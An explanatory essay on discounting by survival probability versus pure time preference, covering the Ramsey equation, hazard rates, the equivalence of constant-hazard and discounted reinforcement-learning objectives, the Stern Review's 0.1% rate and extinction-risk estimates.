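# Discounting by survival probability and zero pure time preference

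## Discount rates, time preference and hazard rates

Discounting means giving a benefit or cost less weight the later it comes. A government discounts when it decides whether to build a sea wall today to hold back floods in eighty years, and a worker discounts when she decides how much to put into a pension. Economists and moral philosophers have argued for more than a century over how much discounting is justified, and on what grounds. One ground is that the agent may not be around later. The worker may die before she retires, a society may go extinct before a flood reaches its sea wall, and someone may shut a machine down before it receives its reward.

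An agent in that position has a reason to favour the near future even if it cares about all times equally. Under survival discounting, the agent acts on that reason alone. It weights utility (how well things go for whoever is affected) at each future time only by the probability that the ending has not come by then. Such an agent is impatient in the sense used here, since it gives later rewards less weight in choice, whatever the reason. But it has no pure time preference, which is the narrower case of giving a unit of utility less weight only because it comes later.

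Pure time preference is easy to confuse with other reasons for discounting, because choices alone rarely reveal which reason is at work. Suppose someone takes £100 today over £110 next year. She may expect to be richer next year, doubt that the payer will keep the promise, suspect that she will be dead, or simply care less about next year. Only the last of these is pure time preference. In *Time discounting and time preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) review three decades of research on such choices and stress that time preference is separate from the many other considerations that influence them. They also try to explain why the discount rates implied by people's choices vary so widely from study to study.

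### Consumption and utility

Discounting can apply to consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, or to utility. Most public arguments about "the discount rate" concern consumption. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) considers a trade in which society gives up an amount k of consumption today to get one unit back at a later time t. The largest k at which the trade is worth making is the weight on consumption at t, and the discount rate r is the proportional rate at which that weight falls as t increases. If r is constant, the weight is exp(−rt). At 3% a year, consumption a century away gets a weight of about 0.05.

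Small differences in r compound into large differences in present value. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used 1.4% a year, while the American economist William Nordhaus used 5%. Greaves attributes nearly all of their disagreement over how much to spend on cutting emissions to this difference. Preventing £1 million of damage a hundred years from now justifies spending up to about £247,000 today at Stern's rate, but under £7,000 at Nordhaus's.

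The standard way to arrive at r is a formula that economists call the Ramsey equation, after Frank Ramsey, who wrote a founding paper on optimal saving in 1928:

r = ρ + θg

- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its power to add utility as people get richer. With θ = 1, an extra pound does half as much for someone who already consumes twice as much. With θ = 2 it does a quarter as much.
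- ρ is the discount rate on utility itself.

(Greaves writes δ for ρ and η for θ.) The right-hand side is a sum because the value of an extra unit of consumption at time t is a product: the utility it adds at t multiplied by the weight given to utility at t. The weight shrinks at rate ρ, and the added utility shrinks at rate θg because people grow richer. The product of two quantities that shrink at constant rates shrinks at the sum of those rates.

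So a positive r need not involve any indifference to the future. If θ = 1.5, growth is 2% a year and ρ = 0, then r is 3%. After a century, people consume about 7.4 times as much as today, and an extra unit of consumption adds about a twentieth of the utility it would add now. A planner who cared about those people as much as her contemporaries would still discount their consumption at 3%, for the same reason that she would rather give a pound to a poor person than to a rich one. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out that if unmanaged climate change left future generations very poor, later consumption might deserve more weight than present consumption, which would make the discount rate negative.

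Kenneth Arrow called the θg term "fairly uncontroversial" and the presence of ρ "very controversial". Disputes about θg concern how rich people will be and how much good an extra pound will do them. These disputes can be hard to settle, but settling them would not determine how an agent should weigh equal amounts of utility at different times. What follows concerns only ρ.

### Pure time preference

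Chichilnisky and colleagues define pure time preference by comparing two lives that are identical except that one starts now and the other starts later. The rate of pure time preference determines how much the later life counts relative to the earlier one. At 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts about half as much as one that starts today (1.02⁻³⁵ ≈ 0.5). A life that starts in 70 years counts a quarter as much, and one that starts in 350 years about a thousandth as much, so saving one person today would outrank saving nine hundred people then.

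The comparison holds everything except the date fixed. The later life is no richer than the earlier one, so θg plays no part, and it is no less certain to happen. If there were a fair chance that nobody would be alive in 350 years, an evaluator might give the later life less weight for that reason, which is separate from its date.

In discrete time it is often easier to work with the discount factor γ, the weight that pure time preference gives to utility one period ahead relative to utility now. If ρ includes only pure time preference, then γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A rate of 2% gives a γ of about 0.98, and utility t periods ahead gets the weight γᵗ. An agent with zero pure time preference has γ = 1 and gives a unit of utility the same weight at every date.

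The definition applies both to a person considering her own life and to a society considering future generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues insist on separating the two cases in moral questions, since a person's eagerness to have her own pleasures early is no obvious reason to count other people less because they are born late. But they do see a parallel between mortality, which gives a person one reason to discount her own future, and possible extinction, which gives a society a reason to discount its own.

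### Hazard and survival

A hazard rate is the chance that the ending comes in the next period, given that it has not come already. The survival probability S(t) is the chance, seen from the start, that the ending has not come by time t. Each determines the other. In period t the hazard is

p(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t−1),

which is the formula Chichilnisky and colleagues use for extinction, in slightly different notation. If the hazard is the same number p in every period, the agent has to get past it t times in a row, and

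S(t) = (1 − p)ᵗ.

The hazard rate is the chance that the ending comes in a given period, given that it has not come already. With a constant hazard of 1%, the chance at the outset that the ending will come in exactly the hundredth period is only about 0.37%, because the agent will probably be gone by then. An agent that does reach the hundredth period still faces a 1% chance of ending in it, because a constant hazard does not depend on how long the agent has survived.

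In continuous time there are no periods to count, and the hazard becomes a rate λ(s) at each moment s. Survival depends on how much hazard has accumulated:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds),

or just exp(−λt) when λ is constant. The two versions agree if λ = −ln(1 − p). For small hazards the difference is negligible, and even a hazard of 5% per period corresponds to a λ of only about 5.13%.

| Hazard per period | Survival to 10 periods | Survival to 100 periods | Survival to 1,000 periods |
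|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.006 | about 5 × 10⁻²³ |

With a constant hazard, the average wait for the ending is 1/p periods, or 1,000, 100 and 20 periods for the three rows. An agent has a little over a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, and its chance of surviving further soon becomes small. A hazard that hardly matters over ten periods can therefore make survival very unlikely over a thousand. The length of a period matters as much as the percentage. At 1% a year, an agent has about a 90% chance of surviving a decade, while at 1% a day it has about a 2.5% chance of surviving a year.

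The definition allows the hazard rate to change over time, as an adult's yearly chance of dying rises with age. It also allows the agent to influence the hazard. Chichilnisky and colleagues consider only background dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the slow brightening of the sun, and assume that human action has a negligible effect on them. They therefore work with a fixed hazard, which the agent's choices do not alter but which may still vary over time.

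### The trouble with endless futures

An agent with no pure time preference sets γ to 1 and adds up utility across all times. This works over a finite future, but over an infinite one the totals may be infinite or undefined. A stream that yields one unit of utility in every period sums to infinity, and so does one that yields two, so the totals don't show that the second is better. A stream that alternates between +1 and −1 has no total, because its running sum keeps switching between 1 and 0. Greaves points out that a ranking by undiscounted totals therefore leaves some pairs of streams unranked and has no best stream for the agent to aim at. Discounting removes both problems by keeping the totals finite: if γ is 0.99 and each period's utility is between −1 and +1, every stream has a total between −100 and 100.

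Two results from the 1960s limit the prospects for a ranking that treats all periods alike without relying on totals. They are impatience theorems, which prove that preferences over infinite utility streams must favour earlier utility if they meet certain axioms. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for at least some broad classes of streams. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a later version from 1972 with five axioms. Continuity means that a small change to a stream cannot move it far in the ranking. Sensitivity means that a change in the first period alone sometimes affects the ranking. Independence means that what happens in some periods doesn't affect how the agent ranks what happens in the others. Stationarity means that if two streams share the same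 first period, removing it and moving every later period forward by one leaves their ranking unchanged. Monotonicity means that a stream at least as good in every period is at least as good overall. Any complete ranking that satisfies all five is a discounted sum with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, although the axioms don't fix the factor, which could be 0.999999. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, started from equal treatment. His theorem, which Lauwers says he credited to Yaari, is that no complete ranking can be continuous, count a stream as strictly better whenever one period improves and none gets worse, and also stay indifferent when two periods swap their utilities. Chichilnisky and colleagues respond to these results by including the eventual extinction of humanity in the ranking.

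### A hazard in the place of a preference

Koopmans wanted to define impatience for an individual consumer. In a passage that Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, he explains that he gave this consumer an infinite future to avoid the complications of ageing and a finite life. His axioms still produce impatience, which therefore does not depend on any risk that the consumer's life will end.

The climate literature contains the opposite case. Greaves lists the values that economists have given to the terms of the Ramsey equation, including Stern's rate of pure time preference of 0.1% a year. She notes that this figure actually represents existential risk, here the risk that humanity comes to an end. As a constant hazard rate, it gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving another century, as in the first row of the table. Stern's ρ is therefore above zero, but none of it comes from caring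 less about people because they live later.

An agent that is certain to live forever and has a γ of 0.99 gives utility a hundred periods away a weight of 0.366. An agent with no pure time preference and a constant hazard of 1% gives utility the same weight at that date and every other. Under conditions that can be stated exactly, the two agents will make the same choices. Both are impatient in the broad sense, but does the second agent have any time preference if its ρ contains only a hazard?

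## Why a patient agent under a constant hazard chooses like a discounter

Suppose an agent with zero pure time preference receives a reward r₀ now, r₁ after one period, r₂ after two, and so on, measured in utility. At the end of each period it faces the same chance p of ending, after which it receives nothing. It maximizes its expected total reward. This agent ranks its options exactly as an immortal agent with discount factor γ = 1 − p would.

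### The proof in discrete time

Let T be the last period in which the agent receives a reward. T equals t if the agent gets past the hazard t times and then ends, which has probability (1 − p)ᵗp. Its total is r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, a sum that stops at a random point. A sum over all periods is easier to handle, so attach to each reward a switch 1{T ≥ t}, which is 1 if the agent is still there in period t and 0 if it isn't:

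r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T = Σₜ 1{T ≥ t} rₜ

The agent cares about the expected value of this total. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected value of a switch is just the probability that it is on. Here that is the survival probability S(t) = (1 − p)ᵗ, so

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] = Σₜ (1 − p)ᵗ rₜ

An immortal agent with discount factor γ = 1 − p also maximises the right-hand side. But in this derivation the powers of 1 − p are the probabilities that the agent survives to receive each reward, and no step reduces a reward's weight merely because it comes late.

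Suppose a reward of 10 is available in each of three periods and the agent faces a 20% hazard between periods. The agent has a 20% chance of ending after the first reward with a total of 10, a 16% chance of ending after the second with 20, and a 64% chance of collecting all 30. The expected total is 2 + 3.2 + 19.2 = 24.4. Discounting each reward by the probability of surviving to receive it gives 10 + 8 + 6.4, which is also 24.4.

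Exchanging the expectation and the infinite sum is valid here if the rewards are bounded, though it is not valid in general. If no reward is larger than B in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed B/p in size, so a constant hazard keeps the expected total finite over an endless future without any pure time preference. If the rewards are themselves uncertain, rₜ stands for the expected reward in period t, provided that the rewards are independent of when the agent ends.

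Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach the same result for a selfish person who faces two hazards in each period, a chance m of dying individually and a chance M of human extinction. They multiply the probability of each possible lifespan by the utility the person would get from it, then add the results. Utility in period t counts in every lifespan that lasts at least that long, so its total weight is (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ. The survival probabilities multiply, so the combined hazard per period is m + M − mM. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, that is 1.099%. Growiec and Prettner call the discount rate the sum of m and M, which is very nearly right when both are small. A purely selfish person has no reason to treat the two hazards differently, because either one ends all the utility that person would get.

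### Continuous time

In continuous time the agent receives utility at a rate r(t) until a random moment T. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of lasting beyond t is exp(−λt), and the same switch turns the expected total into

E[∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt] = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) r(t) dt

If γ = exp(−λ), the weight at time t is γᵗ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give this formula in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* and interpret γ as the probability per time step that the process continues. As λ approaches zero, γ approaches 1 and the agent comes to weight future rewards as much as present ones, while as λ grows without limit, γ approaches zero and only the present matters.

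A constant hazard continues to match a constant discount factor as time passes. If the agent survives to time s, its chance of reaching a later time t is S(t)/S(s), or exp(−λ(t − s)). It therefore applies the same weights looking forward from s as it did from the start, and so does an immortal agent with a constant γ. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that a constant hazard gives the only survival function with this "memory-less" property. An agent that prefers 150 units in 40 periods to 100 units in 10 will still prefer the 150 after 10 periods, when it could take the 100 immediately.

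### Markov decision processes

So far the agent has chosen between fixed streams of reward. Often what it can do later depends on what it does now, and the standard model for this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, the goal is usually a policy that maximises a sum of rewards discounted by γ.

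We can turn such a process, with an immortal agent and a γ below 1, into a second process in which the agent doesn't discount but can end. The second process has one added absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. From every other state, whatever the agent does, it enters the absorbing state with probability 1 − γ. With probability γ, its next state follows the original probabilities.

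Let V(s) be the best expected total the agent can get starting from s. In the new process, without any discounting,

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + (1 − γ) · 0 + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the ordinary states s′. The middle term is zero. What remains is the Bellman equation of the original process, the equation that its discounted values satisfy. With bounded rewards and γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so the two processes have the same values and the same best actions. Fedus and colleagues state the equality for every policy, good or bad, and for every state and action.

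Schultheis and colleagues describe this construction in an appendix, but they give the probability of entering the terminal state as γ when it should be 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the printed version would give the agent a 99% chance of ending at every step.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) credits the underlying identity to a textbook by Martin Puterman. One of its examples of a random ending is someone shutting down a robot. It lists this separately from cases in which γ expresses the time value of rewards, such as a preference for having them early. A learning algorithm handles both cases the same way because it uses the value of γ, not the reason for it.

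If γ is meant to represent a hazard, its value implies a lifetime. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats discounting as a rough model of a process with a finite life, and considers one that takes a step every hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ has to be about 0.999998 per step. With yearly steps, it would be about 0.982. An hourly γ of 0.99 would mean an average life of 100 hours, so anyone who uses it for a machine built to last decades must be discounting for some other reason.

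### An example: 100 units now or 150 later

Suppose the patient agent can have 100 units of utility now, or 150 units in 30 periods if it survives that long. If there is no hazard, it waits for the 150 units.

An agent with no pure time preference chooses between 100 now and 150 in 30 periods, which it receives only if it survives. At a hazard of 2% per period, it has a 54.5% chance of surviving, so the later reward is worth 150 × 0.98³⁰, or about 82, and the agent takes the 100. At 1%, its chance of surviving is 74.0%, so the later reward is worth about 111 and it waits. The agent is indifferent when (1 − p)³⁰ = 100/150, which gives a hazard p of about 1.34%. Immortal agents with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 make the same two choices.

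The example fits the rule of waiting as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies this rule to problems from animal behaviour to economics. Going from 100 to 150 in 30 periods means continuous growth of about 1.35% per period. A 2% hazard gives a λ of 2.02%, which is above that growth rate, and a 1% hazard gives a λ of 1.005%, which is below it.

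The rule also determines when to stop waiting. For a reward that starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount each period, Tannira and Bettencourt find that the best time to collect is one divided by the discount rate, or 20 periods at a rate of 5%. If the whole 5% is a hazard, 20 periods is also the agent's average lifetime, and it has only a 37% chance of living to collect. It still waits that long because doing so maximises its average reward.

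### What choices reveal

Now give the agent a hazard p and a discount factor γ below 1 as well. Utility t periods away gets a weight of γᵗ because of its date and (1 − p)ᵗ because the agent may not be there, so the full weight is

[γ(1 − p)]ᵗ

Choices under a constant hazard depend only on the product γ(1 − p), so an observer who infers from them that the product is 0.98 cannot determine γ and p separately. The three agents below all have a product of 0.98. Each takes the 100 units over the 150 and would need about 183 units in 30 periods to make waiting worthwhile.

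| Source of impatience | γ | Hazard p | Reward in 30 periods that matches 100 now | The same, with the hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | 1 | 2% | 183 | 100 |
| Pure time preference only | 0.98 | 0 | 183 | 183 |
| Some of each | 0.99 | 1.01% | 183 | 135 |

An observer can infer even the product only if they know what the rewards are worth to the agent. Tannira and Bettencourt stress that a reward that grows more slowly looks just like a higher discount rate. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) restates a more general econometric result, that choice data cannot identify a discount factor without further restrictions.

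Outside information about the hazard sometimes helps. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments by Matousek and colleagues, in which adults' average discount rate is about 0.33 a year. If mortality alone were responsible, those adults would have roughly a 25% chance of dying every year, so most of that rate must come from something else, though not necessarily from pure time preference. Tannira and Bettencourt also find mortality far too weak to explain the impatience seen in people and animals, and suggest that uncertain rewards, missed opportunities and closeness to subsistence account for much of the rest.

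A more direct test is to change the hazard. The last column of the table shows how each agent chooses once the hazard is removed and the agent knows it. The agent that faced only a hazard now waits for anything over 100. The agent with only pure time preference still wants 183, and the mixed agent wants 135. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* recommends this kind of variation, which changes the value of the future without changing current payoffs. One of its examples is a study of demand for game consoles that relied on changes in the expected quality of future releases.

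To tell the three agents apart, the tester has to set the hazard to a known level, such as zero. Exposing all three to the same extra 1% risk would multiply each product by 0.99, and they would still choose alike. Tannira and Bettencourt call for related experiments that would vary the growth of rewards separately from hazards.

The other test offers rewards that arrive whether or not the agent survives, such as money for its children. If the agent values such a reward equally whether it lives or dies, its discounting depends only on γ and not on its own hazard. The required amounts are again those in the last column.

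Growiec and Prettner's model shows the same effect. When a person values the utility of a whole dynasty, and births exactly replace deaths, the discount rate includes only the extinction hazard and not individual mortality. With a death hazard of 2% per period and an extinction hazard of 0.1%, a selfish person values 150 units in 30 periods at about 79, while someone who counts the whole dynasty values them at about 146. If the alternative is 100 units now, the selfish person takes it and the other waits, though neither has any pure time preference.

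If the agent waits in this test, that is good evidence that the hazard caused its earlier impatience. A refusal to wait is harder to interpret, because the agent may have a pure time preference or may not care what happens after it has gone. The test can't be applied to human extinction, because no one would be left to receive the reward.

*Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) offers some evidence on whether people treat a risk of ending and a shrinking payoff as interchangeable. Subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. In one version, the game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. In another, subjects played four certain rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, before random ending began. A risk-neutral player has the same incentives in both.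 Subjects cooperated most in the version with random ending throughout, and more of them always defected when payoffs shrank first.

That is a reason not to assume that people respond to the two identically, but it doesn't measure pure time preference, because the experimenters imposed the shrinkage. The versions also differed in expected length (four rounds against seven), and a repeated game of this kind allows many reasonable strategies.

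Such experiments also assume that subjects are risk neutral, but paying them only for the last period can remove that assumption. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* compares this scheme with paying subjects for every period. The game ends in period t with probability (1 − p)ᵗp, so under last-period pay a subject's expected utility is p times the discounted sum of utilities, however risk-averse the subject is.

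### The conditions

The equivalence depends on four conditions, and each fails in its own way.

- The hazard is fixed. If the agent's actions affect it, the weight on the future differs from one action to another and no single γ can replace it, as Dewanto and Gallagher warn. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the chance of continuing is α(s, a), so the effective discount factor γα(s, a) changes with the state and the action.
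- The hazard is constant and the agent knows what it is. If it varies over time, the right weights are still S(t), but they don't shrink at a steady rate. If the agent is unsure of a constant rate, its expected survival probability falls at a declining rate, and Fedus and colleagues show that the result can be a hyperbola.
- The ending is worth zero. If its value depends on what the agent did beforehand, that value belongs in the comparison and the discounted sum leaves it out. (With a fixed hazard, an ending that is equally good or bad whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every option and changes no choice.)
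- The agent is indifferent to risk over total utility. Taking the expectation inside the sum works only because the agent values a gamble over totals at its average, which *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists among the limitations of this kind of preference. Suppose an agent would rather have a sure 100 than a 74% chance of 150. It takes the 100 at a hazard of 1%, while an immortal agent with γ = 0.99 and the same dislike of risk still waits, because it is certain to get the 150.

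## The view that only the risk of an ending justifies discounting

Some philosophers and economists accept survival discounting but reject every other way of giving later utility less weight. They think the rate of pure time preference should be zero and ρ should contain only a hazard. Economists call this extinction discounting when the agent is a whole society and the ending is human extinction.

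### From Sidgwick to Parfit

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, already held both halves of the view. In a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* that Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, he argues that when someone lives cannot affect the value of her happiness "from a universal point of view", so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about her contemporaries. He allows an exception only for uncertainty, because we know less about how our actions will affect people in the distant future and can't be sure that there will be any.

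At the start of his 1928 paper on saving, Frank Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, wrote in 1948 that pure time preference was "a polite expression for rapacity". Neither remark concerns risk. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, points out that Ramsey's framework assumes certainty about the future, so someone can agree with Ramsey and still discount for a hazard.

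Chichilnisky and colleagues count a 1967 paper by the economist James Mirrlees, a theorist of optimal growth, among the sources of extinction discounting. They also recall that he taught exponential discounting at Cambridge in the late 1960s to Peter Hammond, Nicholas Stern and Partha Dasgupta, whose doctorates he supervised. In their 1979 book *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources*, Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal justified extinction discounting by treating the date of extinction as random and considering what someone would choose for society if she didn't know which generation she would belong to. The philosopher John Rawls had applied a similar thought experiment to generations in 1971, but without a risk of extinction.

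In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used the term "probabilistic discount rate" for a rate that represents the falling likelihood of later effects. He disliked the practice because it makes remote harms look less important when they are only less likely. His objection concerns how analysts record the risk, and it is compatible with the claim that a chance of extinction lowers the expected value of a distant benefit.

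### The case against pure time preference

The main argument for a zero rate of pure time preference is impartiality. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the example of curing someone's headache. If the person's psychology, circumstances and what they deserve are the same, it is hard to see how the year could change the value of the cure. Discounting for extinction risk is compatible with this. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive in a given year, a cure planned for that year has 90% of the expected value of a certain cure today, though a headache then would be just as bad.

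Someone who thinks that we may favour people close to us will reject the intuition behind this argument. A second argument, which Greaves takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, relies only on the Pareto principle, which is that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose that Sarah's life would contain 100 units of utility if she lived now and 101 if she lived a century later, and that everyone else's life would be the same either way. A pure time preference of only 0.1% a year reduces the 101 to about 91, so it ranks the earlier life higher, even though that outcome is worse for Sarah and better for nobody.

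Discounting for a hazard doesn't lead to this conflict. If Sarah is certain to live in either case, there is no hazard to discount for. If she would live the later life only if humanity survives another century, which has a 90% chance, then the later life gives her worse prospects, an expected 91 units against 100, and the discounted ranking agrees with her interests. Doubting that the same person could be born in either century would block the example, but it wouldn't give any reason for pure time preference.

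The third argument concerns consistency over time. An evaluator who discounts the past and the future in the same direction must hold that deaths long ago were worse than deaths now. One who discounts only the future can come to regret her choices merely because time has passed. Greaves imagines Ben, who takes 60% off the weight of a pleasure for each day he has to wait but counts all past and present days equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because the two have only 80% of the weight of the one. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, though he has learned nothing new and could have foreseen the regret on Monday. Greaves considers this a fairly mild fault, since Ben never tries to reverse his decision while he still could.

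If Ben instead has no pure time preference but a 60% chance of dying each day, he makes the same choice on Monday. If he is alive on Wednesday, he may again wish that he had waited, but this time he has learned that he survived. His regret is like that of someone who paid to insure a house that didn't burn down.

Chichilnisky and colleagues think the case extends beyond utilitarianism. They suggest that contractualists, Kantians, Aristotelians and believers in rights would all refuse to discriminate by date of birth. However, they offer only a sentence or so for each, and moral theories that permit special concern for one's own family or generation are an obvious difficulty for this claim.

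### Stern's 0.1%

The Stern Review brought this view into an official cost-benefit analysis. It treated its entire ρ of 0.1% a year as a hazard rate, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century.

The Review defended its 0.1% rate mainly against higher ones. It held that only doubt about whether future people will exist can justify giving their utility less weight, so anyone who wants a higher rate has to believe that extinction is more likely. A rate of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The Review did not derive its 0.1% from a list of dangers, and it conceded that even this rate seemed high, because humanity would be unlikely to have survived this long if it had always faced that much risk.

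*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 10⁸⁷. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, known and unknown. At one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider a higher risk virtually ruled out. At one in 87,000 a year, it would have had a 10% chance, and they conclude that the true risk is probably lower still. The inference is somewhat weakened because any species able to make this calculation must have survived so far. But mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests that the natural risk is very small.

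Estimates of the total risk, including war, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers, are much higher. Mintz-Woo reports that an estimate of 10% by 2100 is not unusual among people concerned about such risks, and that in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the century at about even. Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation rather than the species. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, of which natural causes contribute only about one in 10,000. Ord's category includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups for the chance of human extinction by 2100. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports a median of 6% among specialists in the various dangers and 1% among superforecasters, people with strong records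 on shorter-term questions.

| Estimate | As stated | Equivalent constant hazard per year | Weight on utility in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, extinction | 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.905 |
| Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, natural extinction | probably below 1 in 87,000 a year | below 0.0012% | above 0.998 |
| Ord, natural existential risk | 1 in 10,000 in a century | 0.0001% | 0.9999 |
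| Ord, total existential risk | 1 in 6 in a century | 0.18% | 0.833 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 0.924 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 0.987 |

Stern's rate is therefore close to some estimates of the total risk, though nearly eight times what the superforecasters' median implies. All the figures for total risk are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, and Dasgupta has warned against trusting any model to give such probabilities 100 to 200 years ahead. Estimates of natural risk have better evidence behind them and are about a hundredth of Stern's rate or less. If 0.1% is right, almost all of that risk must come from dangers that people create.

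### An original position with a risk of extinction

The risk of an ending can explain why later utility has less expected value, but it does not provide a complete rule for ranking policies over an endless future. Chichilnisky and colleagues try to derive such a rule from impartiality. They imagine a benefactor who chooses for society as if she were about to become one of its members, without knowing which. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had proposed this test independently, and Rawls later called such a situation the original position.

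In a finite population of n people, the benefactor has a 1/n chance of becoming each of them, so her expected utility is the population's average utility. The equal chances follow from a condition that Chichilnisky and colleagues take from the philosopher Patrick Suppes: if two people swap their prospects under every option, the ranking of the options should stay the same. If the benefactor were more likely to become one of the two, the swap could change the ranking.

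With infinitely many people, equal chances are impossible. If each person's chance were the same positive number, the chances would add up to infinity, and if each were zero they would add up to zero. To get round this, Chichilnisky and colleagues make the chances equal given that a person's generation exists. Let generation t have nₜ members, and let σₜ be the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist (the S(t) of the earlier formulas). If μᵢ is the chance of becoming person i, who belongs to generation t, then define

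νᵢ = μᵢ/σₜ

They read νᵢ as the chance of becoming i given that i's generation comes into existence, and they require it to be the same number ν for everyone who might ever live. It follows that μᵢ = νσₜ. The chances of becoming each possible person must add up to 1, so

ν Σₜ σₜnₜ = 1

This equation has a solution exactly when Σσₜnₜ is finite. The sum is N, the expected number of people who will ever live, and ν is then 1/N. With about 130 million births a year and a constant annual hazard of 0.1%, N is about 130 billion. The benefactor therefore has roughly a one-in-130-billion chance of becoming any given person born this year. Her chance of becoming a given person born 690 years from now is half as large, because that person has only a 50% chance of existing.

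The second requirement is that each person's utility lies between fixed limits, with never existing set at zero. Without it, a finite N would not be enough. Suppose the probability of survival halves with each generation while the utility available to each person doubles. Every generation then adds the same expected amount, and the total is infinite even though extinction is certain. If utility has limits, the benefactor's expected utility can't exceed the largest utility one person could have.

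The theorem of Chichilnisky and colleagues is that, for a given sequence of generations, these requirements pick out a single objective if and only if N is finite. The benefactor should maximise the expected value of

W = (1/N) Σₜ σₜ Σ u(yᵢ)

where the inner sum runs over the members of generation t and u(yᵢ) is the utility of person i's whole life. With a fixed population, dividing by N doesn't affect the ranking, so she maximises total utility weighted by the chance of survival. Dasgupta and Heal had reached a similar result for generations of equal size. The later theorem lets their sizes differ, and a further extension lets policy affect how many people are born. In that extension the benefactor maximises the survival-weighted total, so an extra life with utility above zero always counts as an improvement. Many people who reject pure time preference would also reject that.

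The argument also depends on how Chichilnisky and colleagues define equal chances. Suppose that one person is certain to live now and another will live later with probability ½. The expected number of people, N, is then 1.5, and the benefactor has a ⅔ chance of becoming the first person and a ⅓ chance of becoming the second. The second person's weight is half the first's, which matches the survival probability. But the benefactor could instead have an equal chance of becoming anyone who actually lives. If only the first person lives, she becomes that person, and if both live, she has an even chance of becoming either. Her overall chances are then ¾ and ¼, so the second person gets only a third of the first's weight. This lottery also seems impartial, but it leads to maximising expected average utility, and its weights don't match the survival probabilities. Deriving extinction discounting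 from impartiality therefore requires a reason to prefer the first lottery.

### The impatience theorems again

Koopmans and Diamond looked for a ranking of infinite utility streams in which every period is certain to arrive. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid their results by weighting each generation by its probability of existing and ranking only streams in which individual utility is bounded and the expected number of people is finite. Their ranking of these streams is complete and continuous, and a stream ranks higher whenever one person's life improves and nobody's gets worse.

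W satisfies equal treatment only in a modified form. It violates Diamond's condition, which requires indifference when two periods swap their utilities. If the first generation has good lives and the hundredth has neutral ones, swapping them lowers W, because the hundredth generation may never exist. W treats people's utility equally only on the condition that they exist. With a constant hazard and a constant population, W is a discounted sum with factor 1 − p, the form that the five axioms in Lauwers's version of the result require. The theorem therefore still holds, and Chichilnisky and colleagues have shown that an evaluator can accept its conclusion without any pure time preference.

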